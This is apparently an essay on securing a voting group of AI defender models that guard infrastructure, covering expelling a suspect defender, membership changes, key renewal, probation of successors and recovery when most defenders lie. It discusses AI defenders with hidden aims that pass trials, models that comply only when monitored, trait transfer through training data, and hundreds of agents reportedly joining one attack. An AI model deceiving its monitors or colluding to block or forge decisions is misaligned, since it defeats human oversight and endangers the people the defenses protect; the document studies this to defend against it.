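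A single order that removes D and seats H avoids this problem. The seven current members vote on it under their usual threshold of five, and H does not vote. Suppose the order replaces member list 12 with list 13. At least three of its five signatures come from honest defenders, which from then on refuse to vote under list 12. At most four members might still use the old list, one too few for a quorum. The group still has seven members after the change, and if H turns out to be faulty as well as B, only two of the seven are faulty.

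The swap works only if H is ready to start at once. H therefore has to receive the data from D's three areas for some time before the swap and record what it would have reported, without having a vote or any control over equipment. The group also has to decide separately, before the swap, whether to trust H at all.

### Reassign the watchers before the removal

If no successor is ready, other defenders have to cover D's areas. Suppose each watcher independently misses 10% of real attacks. Three watchers all miss one attack in 1,000 and two both miss one in 100, so removing D makes an unseen attack ten times as likely in each of its areas. If the group also removes B, F is the only watcher left on the water supply, where an unseen attack becomes a hundred times as likely as it was with three watchers. Four other areas are left with two watchers each. Removing any other two defenders has the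 same effect, because every pair shares one area.

A disagreement is also hard to settle with only two watchers. If D was sound and B is lying, B can report that the water is clean while F reports an intrusion, and the four defenders that don't watch the water supply have no third report to break the tie.

Stand-ins can restore the third watcher everywhere:

| Area | Watchers left after D | Stand-in |
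|---|---|---|
| Power grid | A, E | G |
| Water supply | B, F | A |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | C, G | B |

A, B and G now watch four areas each, and some pairs share two areas instead of one. For example, A and G share the payment systems and the power grid, so if both were Byzantine they could outvote the third watcher in both areas. Any assignment would have such overlaps, because seven areas with three watchers each contain 21 pairs of watchers, and six defenders can form only 15 different pairs. The best the designer can do is make sure that no pair shares three areas, as this table does.

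The stand-ins should start before D leaves. A, B, D and F then all watch the water supply for a few days. If B and D are both lying, their false reports no longer outnumber the true ones. The auditor can also compare each stand-in's reports with those of the experienced watchers. A stand-in that is new to an area will probably miss more attacks than the experienced watchers do. If G misses 30% of attacks on the power grid while A and E each miss 10%, all three will miss three attacks in 1,000, which is fewer than A and E would both miss without G.

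If the defenders can handle the extra work, a designer could give every area a fourth watcher from the start. With seven defenders, each would watch four areas instead of three. Every area would still have at least three watchers after the loss of any one defender, and at least two after the loss of any two. The group could then remove D in an emergency without reassigning anyone first.

### Attacks timed to the handover

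An attacker who knows when D will leave can wait until then to attack. An attacker who can stage false alarms can get D suspended and then attack the water supply while only B and F are watching. A wrongful suspension is therefore more harmful than you would estimate from the average loss of coverage, because the attacker chooses when and where to attack.

Keeping the date secret from outsiders helps a little, but an attacker who controls any of the seven will learn it. The group gains more by shortening the weak period and limiting what an attacker could do in it. It can hand over routine areas one at a time. While DNA orders have only two watchers, it can hold back every doubtful order until the third is in place, though this delays customers somewhat. It should also put off routine restarts until all seven areas have three watchers again, and have people ready to check the readings from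 any area where the two remaining watchers disagree.

D's sensors should keep running throughout. The group needs to stop D from making decisions and controlling equipment, and it can do both without switching off the sensors. If D was the only defender with access to some of them, the layout is faulty, and the designer should fix it long before any expulsion.

### Whether an empty seat counts for or against action

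Nuclear reactor engineers have long had to decide what to do with a voter that is out of service. *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, describes the automatic shutdown system in one family of American reactors. Four separate channels, each with its own sensors, measure conditions such as cooling system pressure. If two of the four measure an unsafe value for the same condition, the system cuts the power that holds up the control rods. The rods then fall into the core and stop the reactor, which engineers call a trip.

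When a channel needs maintenance, operators can bypass it, which removes its vote. The reactor then trips if two of the other three channels agree. The NRC notes that, with one channel bypassed, no single further failure can cause a needless trip or prevent a necessary one. Three channels would meet its redundancy requirement, and the fourth lets operators take one out. The extra channel has the same purpose as the additional members in the 3f + 2k + 1 rule, though a reactor needs fewer of them because its channels are not expected to send deceptive signals.

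The alternative is to leave the missing channel tripped, so that it always votes for shutdown and only one vote from the other three is needed. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), some plants test their channels this way, but many now use bypass because a single failure can more easily upset a one-out-of-three system. The company also says the NRC allows testing in bypass for a limited time because the added risk is very small. Curtiss-Wright sells equipment for bypass testing, so it has an interest in the comparison.

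Defenders have the same choice. If D's seat is empty and the threshold stays at five, the group needs five votes from the six remaining members, as in a bypass. If the rules count D's seat as a vote for action, four votes from the remaining members are enough. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier table on thresholds, including a 10% error rate for each defender.

| Treatment of D's seat | Votes needed | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Chance of failing to act on a real attack |
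|---|---|---|---|
| D present and sound | 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| Bypass | 5 of 6 | 0.006% | 11% |
| Automatic vote for action | 4 of 6 | 0.13% | 1.6% |

Bypass makes the group less likely to act than it was with all seven members, so the group misses four times as many real attacks. The automatic vote makes the group more likely to act, so it raises about seven times as many false alarms. The automatic vote also helps liars who want to force an action, because two liars would have to mislead only two honest defenders instead of three.

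A reactor has one protective action, and a needless shutdown mostly means lost electricity, so a tripped channel can be a reasonable default there. Disconnecting a hospital network by mistake may injure patients, so an empty seat should never count in favor of doing it. Holding back a suspicious DNA order is closer to the reactor's case, since a mistake there does little harm. The designer should therefore set the default separately for each type of action, before any seat is empty, because an attacker who could choose the default during a crisis would gain a vote. An automatic vote also has to count for one side only. If D's seat could supply the last vote needed for either an order to disconnect the hospitals or an order to keep them connected, two liars could make both orders valid.

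An 11% chance of missing an attack is too high to accept for long. Bypass suits an absence of minutes or hours, when people can be on call to approve an action that falls one vote short, but not a seat that stays empty for months.

The reactor also has an interlock that prevents operators from bypassing the same measurement in more than one channel at a time. A defense could copy this with a rule that no two watchers of the same area may be out at once. Since any two of the seven watchers share an area, the rule would allow only one planned absence at a time.

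The comparison with reactors has limits. A reactor's four channels measure the same quantity and compare it with a fixed setting, so engineers can test each one against a known input and predict how it will fail. Engineers also have decades of failure records for pressure sensors, and nobody has comparable data for AI defenders.

### Restart defenders on a schedule

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) describes a system that limits how long an undetected intruder can stay by restarting every computer in a group in turn, including those no one suspects. A timer that the intruder cannot change remotely hands control to a small monitoring program in read-only memory. The monitor saves the computer's records and reboots it with software the monitor has checked. The computer then changes its keys so that an intruder who copied the old ones can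 no longer impersonate it. It then compares its records with those of the other members and fetches a correct copy of anything that differs.

A group that does this can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as no more than f members fail within any one window of vulnerability:

T<sub>v</sub> = 2T<sub>k</sub> + T<sub>r</sub>

T<sub>r</sub> is the longest time between a member's failure and its recovery, and T<sub>k</sub> is the longest time between key changes. A message that a member sent under an intruder's control can still count until the keys change. Without that limit, the group might count more than f false messages from members that were faulty at different times.

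Castro and Liskov tested the method on four computers running a file service. A recovery took up to 43 seconds, including 30 for the reboot. They restarted each computer every 3.5 minutes and changed keys every 15 seconds, which gave a window of four minutes at best and made the service 16% slower. With more data to check, a recovery took up to 144 seconds, and the shortest window was 10.5 minutes. The researchers simulated the reboots and the secure hardware, so a real system might be slower.

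They also let a computer go back to work before its recovery is complete, because it may be healthy and losing its vote could leave the group with too few votes. The other computers limit which of its messages they accept, so it can't do lasting damage if it was not healthy. But it is silent while it reboots, and if another of the four is faulty then, the service has to wait. The 2k extra members in the rule from Sousa and colleagues remove that wait.

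An attacker can try to stretch the window by flooding the network, which delays recovery. Castro and Liskov concede that nobody can guarantee a fixed window during such an attack, but their computers time one another's recoveries and can alert an administrator if a recovery takes too long. Sousa and colleagues point out that a compromised computer could also delay its own restart by slowing its clock, so they move the schedule into small trusted components with their own private network.

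Their schedule also reserves time for members that come under suspicion. If a restart takes T<sub>D</sub>, the full cycle takes at least

⌈N/k⌉ × (⌈f/k⌉ + 1) × T<sub>D</sub>

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Nine defenders with f = 2 and k = 1 need 9 × 3 = 27 restart periods per cycle. If a restart and a set of fresh test cases take an hour, an intruder could hold a defender for a little over a day, and to break the group it would have to take over three defenders within that time. Two more members would allow two absences at once. Eleven defenders with k = 2 need only 6 × 2 = 12 periods, so the cycle drops from 27 hours to 12.

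If defenders restart in a fixed order, the attacker can predict which area will be short of a watcher and when. Shuffling the order in every cycle prevents this, but it lets some defenders go longer between restarts, because one that went first in one cycle could go last in the next. With nine defenders and three-hour slots, the longest gap would grow from 27 hours to 51.

Restarting also leaves the original weakness in place. Tanha, Hashim and colleagues (2012), in *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance*, warn that an attacker can break into a restored computer through the same flaw, perhaps faster than before if the first break-in revealed passwords or software versions. They suggest bringing the computer back with a different operating system. The equivalent for an AI defender would be to alternate between models from different suppliers, so that a trick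 that worked on the old model might fail on the new one. That would also limit how long a flaw left by training could remain in any one position in the group. But each alternate model would need its own tests, and changing models would make the group's measured error rates out of date.

The file service's four computers also held identical records, so any of them could repair another's. Defenders lack this advantage because D's information about the power grid only partly overlaps with A's and E's. Restarting D with an empty memory erases what it has learned about normal behavior on the grid, but reloading its old notes may bring back false entries that an intruder planted. A and E can check some of those notes, and D should treat the rest as unconfirmed.

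### Two changes to ordinary security software

Companies have already replaced and updated software defenders on millions of machines, and two events from 2024 show what can go wrong. In June, the US Department of Commerce barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and from updating it there after September 29. In September, Kaspersky's program on many American customers' Windows computers removed itself and installed UltraAV, another company's product. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the move, but many were surprised to find a program they had never chosen.

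Some of those customers would have gone without protection for a time if they had been left to find a new product themselves. The exchange prevented this by using the deep access that antivirus software already has. A defense system could replace D in a similar way, but in this case Kaspersky's software installed its own successor, even though the US government had banned the company as a security risk. If the group expels D for a suspected Byzantine fault, D must have no part in choosing or installing H. The people who depend on the defense also need to know in advance who may replace a defender and how they can object, so that the group can avoid a gap in protection without surprising them.

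The case provides little evidence about the vote, because each computer had one antivirus program with no peers to evaluate it, and a government decided to remove it. A quick installation also doesn't show that the new product protected people as well as the old one.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting break-ins. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could not start again until someone repaired them by hand. No attacker was involved. The update had passed the company's automatic checks and gone to customers everywhere at once. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages, starting with a small share of machines.

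Staging updates matters even more in a group that votes. If a bad update disables one of seven defenders, the other six can still reach the five votes needed to act, but if it disables three, the remaining four cannot. Changes to a shared component, such as the software that counts the votes, are the most dangerous, because a fault there stops every defender, whatever model it runs. A sensible procedure would update one defender at a time, running each on test cases and a period of ordinary traffic before updating the next.

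The Falcon failure was easy to see because the machines stopped within minutes. A defender with a hidden aim could behave well through every stage of a trial, so staging protects much less against deception than against accidents. Staging also takes time, and new information about an attack may be urgent. The designer could send urgent warnings as data, which would reach all seven defenders faster than software changes released in stages. Even data needs a trial on one defender first, if only for a few minutes, because CrowdStrike's faulty update was itself a data file.

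The group should cut off D's access in every area at the same moment, with the stand-ins already watching, but give H control over equipment one area at a time. If the group removed D from the power grid first as a trial, D would be warned while it still had access to the water supply and could act on the warning there.

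## Admit the replacement and cancel the old defender's powers

Suppose five of the seven defenders have signed an order replacing D with H, which changes member list 12 to list 13. Messages take time to arrive, so for a while some defenders will use the old list and others the new one. The designer must ensure that orders approved under the two lists never conflict, that H learns the group's earlier decisions before voting, and that nobody can use D's keys after the replacement.

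### Make every member switch at the same point

Whatever checks votes must not combine signatures from the two lists. If it did, D and H would both count, so the group would in effect have eight voters and a threshold of five. Two liars could then make two conflicting orders valid.

Counting the lists separately solves only part of the problem. Suppose B and F are Byzantine, D is sound, and the vote on disconnecting the hospitals is still open when the list changes. A, C and D vote for disconnection under list 12, while E, G and H vote against it under list 13. B and F sign both orders, so each order has five signatures from members of its own list, although no honest defender has voted twice.

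The defenders can prevent this by numbering their decisions in a single sequence that includes the change of list. If the change from list 12 to list 13 is decision 400, an order signed under list 12 counts only if it is decision 399 or earlier. Otherwise its signatures no longer count, and the group votes again under list 13.

Shangguan (2026), in *Transaction-Driven Dynamic Reconfiguration for Certificate-Based Payment Systems*, applies this idea to a network of computers that approve payments. The computers process ordinary payments in no particular order, but periodically agree on a checkpoint that records all balances. To change the membership, an administrator needs signatures from 2f + 1 current members, which is five out of seven. The signed request then goes into a checkpoint. When an honest member processes that checkpoint, it adopts the new membership list and from then on rejects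 anything signed under the old one. New members receive the checkpoints in advance but cannot vote until the switch.

The design guarantees progress only if 2f + 1 honest members stay on through the change. If two of the seven defenders are liars, all five honest ones have to stay. Replacing D meets that condition if D is one of the liars, but not if D is honest and the group expelled it by mistake. The paper is an early draft with proof sketches and no measurements.

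*It's not a lie if you don't get caught* (Clement, Crooks and colleagues, 2026) describes Gauss, a system that changes the members of a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain by voting) once the newcomers are ready. The old group keeps working while the newcomers load its records. Each member of the new group then reports that it is ready, and the last report marks the switching point. The old members sign certificates that name the new group and the switching point. The new group starts work once it has certificates from f + 1 old members, so at least one comes from an honest member. Anything the old group decides after the switching point is void and has to be submitted again. If a newcomer never becomes ready, the old group can issue a new change order that overrides the first.

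Gauss waits for every member of the new group, so B could hold up H's admission by never reporting ready. A group of defenders could instead wait for H and any four others to report ready.

### Change one member at a time

Some systems work too fast for a single switching point. *Seamless Reconfiguration for DAG BFT* (Hu, Jehl and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which every member issues a signed block of data in each round, and each block points to a quorum of blocks from the round before. The members work out the order of the blocks later, from the pattern of pointers. By the time they agree on a switching point, some of them may already have passed it. They would then have to stop and wait, or throw blocks away.

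Hu and colleagues avoid this by letting both lists operate for four rounds. If the group adds H as an eighth member, the change goes as follows:

1. A trusted party announces the new list and the earliest round in which members may mention it.
2. Members mention the new list in their blocks. A block also counts as marked if it builds on a marked block.
3. When a member finishes a round that contains marked blocks from three members (f + 1), it starts its own transition. It accepts both lists for the next four rounds and adopts the new one at the start of the fourth.
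4. H asks every member it knows of for past blocks and checks the signatures on each. It starts its own transition from a round with blocks from at least five old members, three of them marked. It stays silent for one round, issues blocks in the next two, and takes up its full duties in the fourth.

Honest members may start their transitions up to one round apart. Each list has its own signing keys, so signatures from different lists cannot be combined. It is safe for both lists to be in use during the transition because they differ by only one member, giving them eight distinct members between them. Any five members of the old list and any six of the new one therefore have at least 5 + 6 − 8 = 3 members in common. At least one of those three is honest and votes only once on each block.

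The margin disappears if D leaves and H joins in one step. Five members of list 12 and five of list 13 may share only two members, and both may be liars, as in the hospital example. Replacing D with H in a single order therefore requires a fixed switching point. With overlapping lists, the group has to add H and remove D in two separate changes.

Hu and colleagues also let a group remove a member only if it has at least five, so that four remain. Under their rules, a removed identity can never return, so a defender expelled by mistake would need a new identity and new keys. An urgent removal may have to wait for an earlier change to finish, because transitions cannot overlap.

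| Design | Who approves the change | When members switch | What happens to unfinished business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shangguan | 2f + 1 current members | All at the same checkpoint | Old signatures lapse |
| Clement and colleagues | Left open | All at the last report of readiness | Later decisions by the old group are void |
| Hu and colleagues | A trusted party | Within one round of each other | Blocks from both lists remain valid |

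If one trusted party could change the membership alone, the system would still depend on a single guardian. Hu and colleagues assume such a party for simplicity, but mention that the current members could agree on changes instead. A defense system should use that alternative and require the usual five signatures.

Hu and colleagues offer proofs but no timings, so any delay their method causes has to be counted in rounds. Members never stop issuing blocks, but final decisions may be delayed. Every fourth round, the members randomly draw a block that settles the order of earlier blocks, and only members that accept a single list at that moment can contribute to the draw. A four-round transition always includes one draw, and if it fails, the decisions wait for a later one.

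Stopping the group during a change may add little delay. *Vertical Atomic Broadcast and Passive Replication (Extended Version)* (2024) puts the interruption at four message delays or more, two to halt the old group and the rest to agree on the new one and announce it. At 50 milliseconds per message, four delays take a fifth of a second, while the panels of AI validators in the cloud experiment took one to four seconds to reach a decision. Defenders can therefore tolerate a short stop, and the simpler design is less likely to have bugs. During an attack that floods the network, however, four messages could take minutes, so the old group should keep working until H is ready, as in Gauss, and stop only for the switch.

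### Why a retired defender stays dangerous

After the switch, D's key still produces valid signatures under list 12. The other defenders ignore these signatures, but a power station that has been offline since before the switch still trusts list 12.

Honest defenders that retire may be a greater danger in the long run. Suppose A, C and E leave in good standing over several years, and an attacker later recovers their keys from discarded servers. If the attacker also has the keys of two liars, B and D, it holds five keys from list 12. It can then sign an order to the power station, or a false list 13 with members it chose. The false list looks as valid to the station as the real one.

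Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no more than f members of any list ever come under an attacker's control, even after they have left. For the seven defenders, that means at most two over the life of the system. *Dynamic Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (Guerraoui, Komatovic and colleagues, 2020) also counts departing members toward the fault limit, but suggests that the rule can be relaxed in practice if honest members destroy their private keys when they leave. Anyone who later takes over a former member then cannot send messages in its name.

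The members that stay should do the same, each creating a new key for list 13 and erasing its key for list 12. Someone who breaks into A a year later then finds no old key to steal, and the two liars' keys are three short of a quorum. If the defenders erase the old keys too early and the switch fails, nobody can sign anything. To avoid this, they can follow Clement and colleagues' design, in which old members shut down only after f + 1 of them have certified the handover to the new group.

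Nobody can prove that a key is gone, since a copy may survive in a backup, and a faulty D would keep its own. The designer can reduce the risk of backup copies by keeping the keys in hardware that creates them internally and never releases them.

Expiry dates protect sites that miss the change. Credentials that expire every hour already end D's direct access to equipment, and the member list can expire as well. If a list is valid for 30 days, a station that has been offline for longer stops accepting orders until it gets a current list. The designs by Shangguan and by Clement and colleagues both keep a chain of records in which each group certifies the next, so the station can check every change since the last list it knew. The chain cannot expose a false list signed with five stolen keys, so the station should also compare the list with a source outside the group, such as a fingerprint of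 the current list that a technician brings on paper. An attacker who can turn back the station's clock can defeat the expiry date, so the clock needs protection too.

### Renew the shared key

Equipment is easier to manage if it stores one public key for the whole group instead of seven that keep changing. The defenders can split the matching private key into seven shares so that any five of them, but no fewer, can sign together. D still has its share after it leaves, so the others have to make that share useless without changing the public key.

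In a smaller case, suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The designer draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives the members one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret, 7.

To renew the shares, the members add a random line that passes through zero, such as y = 5x. The sum, y = 7 + 8x, still gives 7 at x = 0, but the shares are now 15, 23 and 31. If the third member has left with its old share of 16 and steals the first member's new share of 15, the line through those two points gives 14.5 at x = 0 instead of 7. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime, and a five-of-seven scheme uses a curve of degree four instead of a line. Every member contributes part of the random curve, so none knows all of it, and then erases its old share.

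After a renewal, an attacker has to collect five shares from the same period, so stealing them slowly over several years no longer works. But renewal cannot help once someone has five matching shares, because those reveal the key. Using a separate key for each list, as in the design by Hu and colleagues, would limit the damage to the old list, but every power station and hospital would have to learn a new public key after each change.

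### Choose a successor that fails differently

Whether H may run the same model as D depends on why D failed. If an intruder used a stolen password, a clean copy of the same model with new credentials may be enough. If D failed because training left a flaw in the model, or because a trick reliably fools it, a fresh copy will have the same weakness. When the cause is unknown, the designer should assume the model is at fault.

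A different supplier is not enough by itself, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. H should also be unlikely to fail together with the defenders it will work beside. Suppose that A and E, the other two watchers of the power grid, both miss 2% of attacks, and that two candidates have the following invented records:

| Candidate | Attacks it misses overall | Attacks it misses among those that A and E both miss | Attacks that all three would miss |
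|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Second | 10% | 15% | 0.3% |

The second candidate makes twice as many mistakes, but only a quarter as many attacks on the grid would go undetected. The auditor has to repeat this comparison for the water supply and the DNA orders, where H would work with different partners.

He and Yu propose choosing the whole group together instead of filling one seat at a time. They compare possible groups by the number of honest members that may endorse a wrong action (e) and the number that may fail to support a right one (u), along with response time, cost, missing abilities and the legal risks of the countries involved. They use the pessimistic end of each estimate for e and u, which sensibly ranks a newcomer with few test results below a candidate with the same error rate and a longer record.

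Whoever supplies the candidates also gains influence over the vote, and good test scores do nothing to limit it.

### Decide what the newcomer may inherit

H needs the current member list, the group's past decisions and the questions still open. It can accept these records from anyone, even from D, because they carry the signatures of a quorum, which H can check itself. H also needs recent sensor data from D's three areas. No quorum has signed those readings, but the other watchers of each area can confirm many of them.

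D's own conclusions are more dangerous. They include its notes on what normal traffic looks like, its labels for past DNA orders and its summaries of old incidents. If D was faulty, some of these may be deliberately false. One line of research suggests that training H on D's conclusions may be unsafe even after someone has checked each one and discarded the bad ones.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a teacher model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it produce unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquired the trait, naming the cat as its favorite animal and making cat puns, although the training data never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the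 GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another team later found it in a small Gemma model.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a designer could avoid the problem by training H differently. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' models, so the researchers focused on open models. Their explanation may therefore not apply to the GPT results.

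Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher with harmful tendencies passed them on to a student through number sequences and written reasoning, even after the data had been filtered. In all these experiments the student trained on the teacher's output, so they don't show that a defender would pick up a hidden aim just by reading D's notes. Still, H should not train on anything D wrote, however innocent it looks, since this precaution is easy to take. The auditor should also check whether any of the other six has trained on D's writing, since they may have learned from D's reports for years.

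Training H on the votes of the six sound defenders would teach it to agree with them even when they are all wrong, and the group would lose the independence it chose H for. Records of what actually happened are safer training material than records of how the group voted.

### Record the newcomer's votes before counting them

During a probation period, H receives the same evidence as the members and signs a vote on every question, but the vote doesn't count. Shangguan's newcomers also follow the group's decisions without a vote, but they only catch up on records, and nobody evaluates their judgment.

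Probation would be very slow if it relied only on real votes. If the group holds 20 action votes in a month and H gets all of them right, the auditor can be 95% confident only that H's error rate is below about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake, and most of them will have to be test cases with known answers. The auditor should compare H's votes with those answers and with later outcomes, because comparing them with the majority's votes would reward H for copying the group's mistakes.

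H may also behave well only while it knows that its votes don't count. In the peer-preservation experiments, some models followed instructions only when they expected monitoring. The designer can make this harder by giving H no sign of when probation ends. H would return the same kind of judgment throughout, and separate software would sign it and start counting it when probation ends. A capable model might still work out the date from changes in the group's decisions.

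He and Yu suggest withdrawing the group's estimates of e and u whenever a model changes. This applies even when a newcomer passes every test, because estimates for one combination of members may not hold for another. They also suggest withdrawing the estimates when an outside audit finds that the group approved something unsafe, or when responses become too slow. D's failure may therefore have invalidated the estimates before H arrived.

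If the seven defenders plan for one Byzantine fault, the fallback threshold of N − f is six votes until the auditor has new figures. At the 10% error rate used earlier, seven sound defenders would then fail to act on about 15% of real attacks, up from 2.6%. If one member is a liar that stays silent, the group would fail to act on 47%. A group of seven that plans for two faults already needs N − f = 5 votes, so the fallback adds no protection and the group has to rely on people.

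### When the seat cannot wait

Careful vetting lowers the risk of admitting another faulty defender, but it leaves the seat empty for longer. How long to vet depends mostly on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose a missed attack does 100 units of damage and a flawed successor does 10. An untested candidate has a 5% chance of being flawed, and each week of vetting halves that chance. With D's seat empty and the threshold still at five, the group misses 11% of attacks instead of 2.6%.

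If the chance of an attack is 1% per week, each week of waiting adds about 0.08 units of expected loss. The first week of vetting prevents 0.25 units, the second prevents 0.125 and the third prevents only about 0.06, so the group should vet H for two weeks. If the chance of an attack is 50% per week, each week of waiting adds about 4 units. Even perfect vetting could prevent only 0.5 units, so the group should seat H at once.

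A rule that allows hasty admission in an emergency gives an attacker a reason to cause one. It could get D expelled, start a visible attack and count on the defenders to admit whichever candidate is available, including one the attacker has tampered with.

The designer can avoid most of this conflict by vetting a spare before anyone needs it. H would stay on permanent probation, with a current copy of the group's records and no vote. When the auditor tests the group, all eight models answer the same cases. The auditor can then estimate e and u for each of the seven groups that H might join by leaving out one defender's answers at a time. This works only if the defenders record their votes before they discuss a case, because otherwise H's arguments could change the others' answers.

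Before each decision, the system that He and Yu describe checks that the group's estimates have not expired and that every model matches the version the auditor tested. A group that includes H could pass that check on its first day if its estimates were ready. Running 500 test cases at about four seconds each takes roughly half an hour, but writing 500 new cases that no defender has seen takes much longer, so the auditor should keep a stock of unused cases.

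A spare costs about as much to run as an eighth defender, and the auditor has to retest it every 30 days even if the group never needs it. The group should still keep at least two spares that run different models. If H is the only spare and runs the same model as D, and that model caused the fault, the group has to admit an unvetted candidate or leave the seat empty.

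## Recover when most of the defenders are faulty

A membership vote can repair the group only while at least five of the seven defenders are sound. If an attacker controls three, the other four cannot expel anyone. If most of the defenders share a blind spot, they may not notice that anything needs repair. The designer therefore needs a recovery method that doesn't depend on the vote.

### What fails at each number of liars

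With seven defenders and a threshold of five, the protections fail one after another as the number of liars grows:

| Liars | Can they block every decision? | Conflicting orders they can create on one question | Honest votes they need to pass a wrong action or expel an honest defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None | 4 |
| 2 | No | None | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Up to 3 | 1 |
| 5 or more | Yes | No limit | 0 |

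Two liars are harmless as long as the other five judge correctly and vote in time. If F joins B and D, the three can block every decision by staying silent, because only four votes remain. They can also wait until A, C, E and G split two to two between two orders, and then sign both, so that each order has five valid signatures.

Four liars need only one honest signature for each order, so three honest defenders are enough for three conflicting orders. This matters most for membership votes, which can have more than two answers. The hospitals, the power stations and the ports could each receive a different list of defenders, all properly signed. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2023), in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities*, give a general limit. With b liars, the number of conflicting decisions is at most

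(N − b) / (q − b)

This gives 4/2 = 2 for three liars and 3/1 = 3 for four. With five liars the denominator is zero, because they reach the threshold without any honest signature.

More liars also control more of what the group sees. Three liars may be all three watchers of one area, as B, D and F are for the water supply. This is true of one in five possible trios. Four in five possible groups of four include all the watchers of some area, and any five defenders include all the watchers of exactly two areas. When every watcher of an area is a liar, the honest members have no true report from it, however carefully they vote.

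Honest mistakes can lead to the same wrong action. For example, five sound defenders might mistake a software update for an attack. They leave no proof of a fault because none of them signs two conflicting votes, but they may change their votes when someone shows them better evidence.

### When the majority was wrong

On November 27, 2008, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during an end-of-lease check of the aircraft's systems, killing all seven people on board. The A320 has three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and uses them to prevent a stall. According to BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving while the plane was in level flight at about 32,000 feet. Water had entered them during preparation for repainting and then frozen, according to *A320, vicinity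 Perpignan France, 2008*, a summary of the accident.

The two frozen sensors agreed, so they outvoted the third, which still worked. Their readings had been right for level flight, and nothing looked wrong until the crew slowed the plane to test the stall protection. The protection did not activate at the speed where it should have. The crew kept slowing down, the plane stalled, and they could not recover it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew did not know about the ice and ran the test at a fairly low altitude. BEA's *Hands across the sea* (2011) says that they were demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. Nobody corrected the vote in time, although the airspeed showed that something was wrong.

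In February 2025, most of the client software on Holesky, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, accepted an invalid chain of records. Participants run this software to check the records and vote on them. The programs that correctly rejected the chain were outvoted, so people had to coordinate the repair.

The third case involves AI agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face the month before. No rule let the other 500 vote on what those agents did, so no voting threshold failed. The case is evidence that AI agents' behavior can be strongly correlated. If each agent had decided independently and had been unlikely to join, hundreds of them would almost never have joined the same attack. The same share of seven defenders would be four, enough to block every decision and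 to pass a wrong one if a single honest defender voted with them.

### Use the liars' signatures against them

Two conflicting orders do harm, but anyone who holds both can use the signatures to identify defenders that lied. If each order has signatures from five of the seven defenders, at least three defenders must have signed both.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli use such proofs in ZLB, a payment system meant to recover even when an attacker controls more than half of its members. Its voting protocol, Basilic, separates two narrower kinds of fault from Byzantine ones. A deceitful member sends conflicting messages but otherwise follows the protocol. A benign one never sends conflicting messages, though it may crash or send outdated ones. With t Byzantine, d deceitful and c benign members, agreement is possible only if

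N > 3t + d + 2c

and Basilic achieves it whenever this holds. Seven members can therefore survive two Byzantine faults, as in the classical design, or two deceitful and two benign members at once, which makes four faulty members out of seven.

Basilic gains this extra tolerance by dropping a member as soon as there is proof that it equivocated, and lowering the vote threshold by one each time. After dropping two deceitful members, the group has five members and needs three votes, so the three honest members can still decide if the other two are silent. Lowering the threshold would be dangerous if a dropped defender were only suspected, but here every dropped member has been proven faulty.

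ZLB adds a way to recover after conflicting decisions have gone out. Suppose that B, D, E and F are liars. With A's vote, all four sign an order to disconnect the hospitals. B, D and E also sign the opposite order, along with C and G. Recovery then goes as follows:

1. A, C and G compare the signed orders and find that B, D and E signed both.
2. They stop the current vote and ignore those three. Four members are left, of which only F is a liar, and three votes are enough to decide.
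3. The four agree on whom to expel, adding any further proofs that have turned up.
4. In a separate vote, they admit as many newcomers as they expelled.
5. They merge the two conflicting decisions into one record.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that this works with a threshold of two-thirds if fewer than five-ninths of the members are deceitful or Byzantine. If the members can tolerate a temporary disagreement about whom to expel, the limit rises to just under two-thirds. In both versions, the Byzantine and benign members together must make up less than a third of the group. Seven defenders with a threshold of five can recover from four liars if at most two of them do anything worse than equivocate.

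*Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) relies on similar arithmetic. If an attacker holds less than two-thirds of the seats, and the proofs remove at least a third of all members, the attacker then holds less than half of the remaining seats. The remaining members keep the longest sequence of past decisions that more than half of them had built on, and resume from there.

These methods depend on the liars exposing themselves. That is reasonable to expect in a payment system, where an attacker signs contradictory messages to spend the same money twice. But an attacker who wants malware to spread through hospitals can have three defenders abstain, which leaves the group unable to act and produces no contradictory signatures to prove guilt. Four liars and one mistaken honest defender can also pass a single wrong order without signing anything contradictory. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli acknowledge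 that with five liars, recovery may never start, because the liars don't need to involve the honest members.

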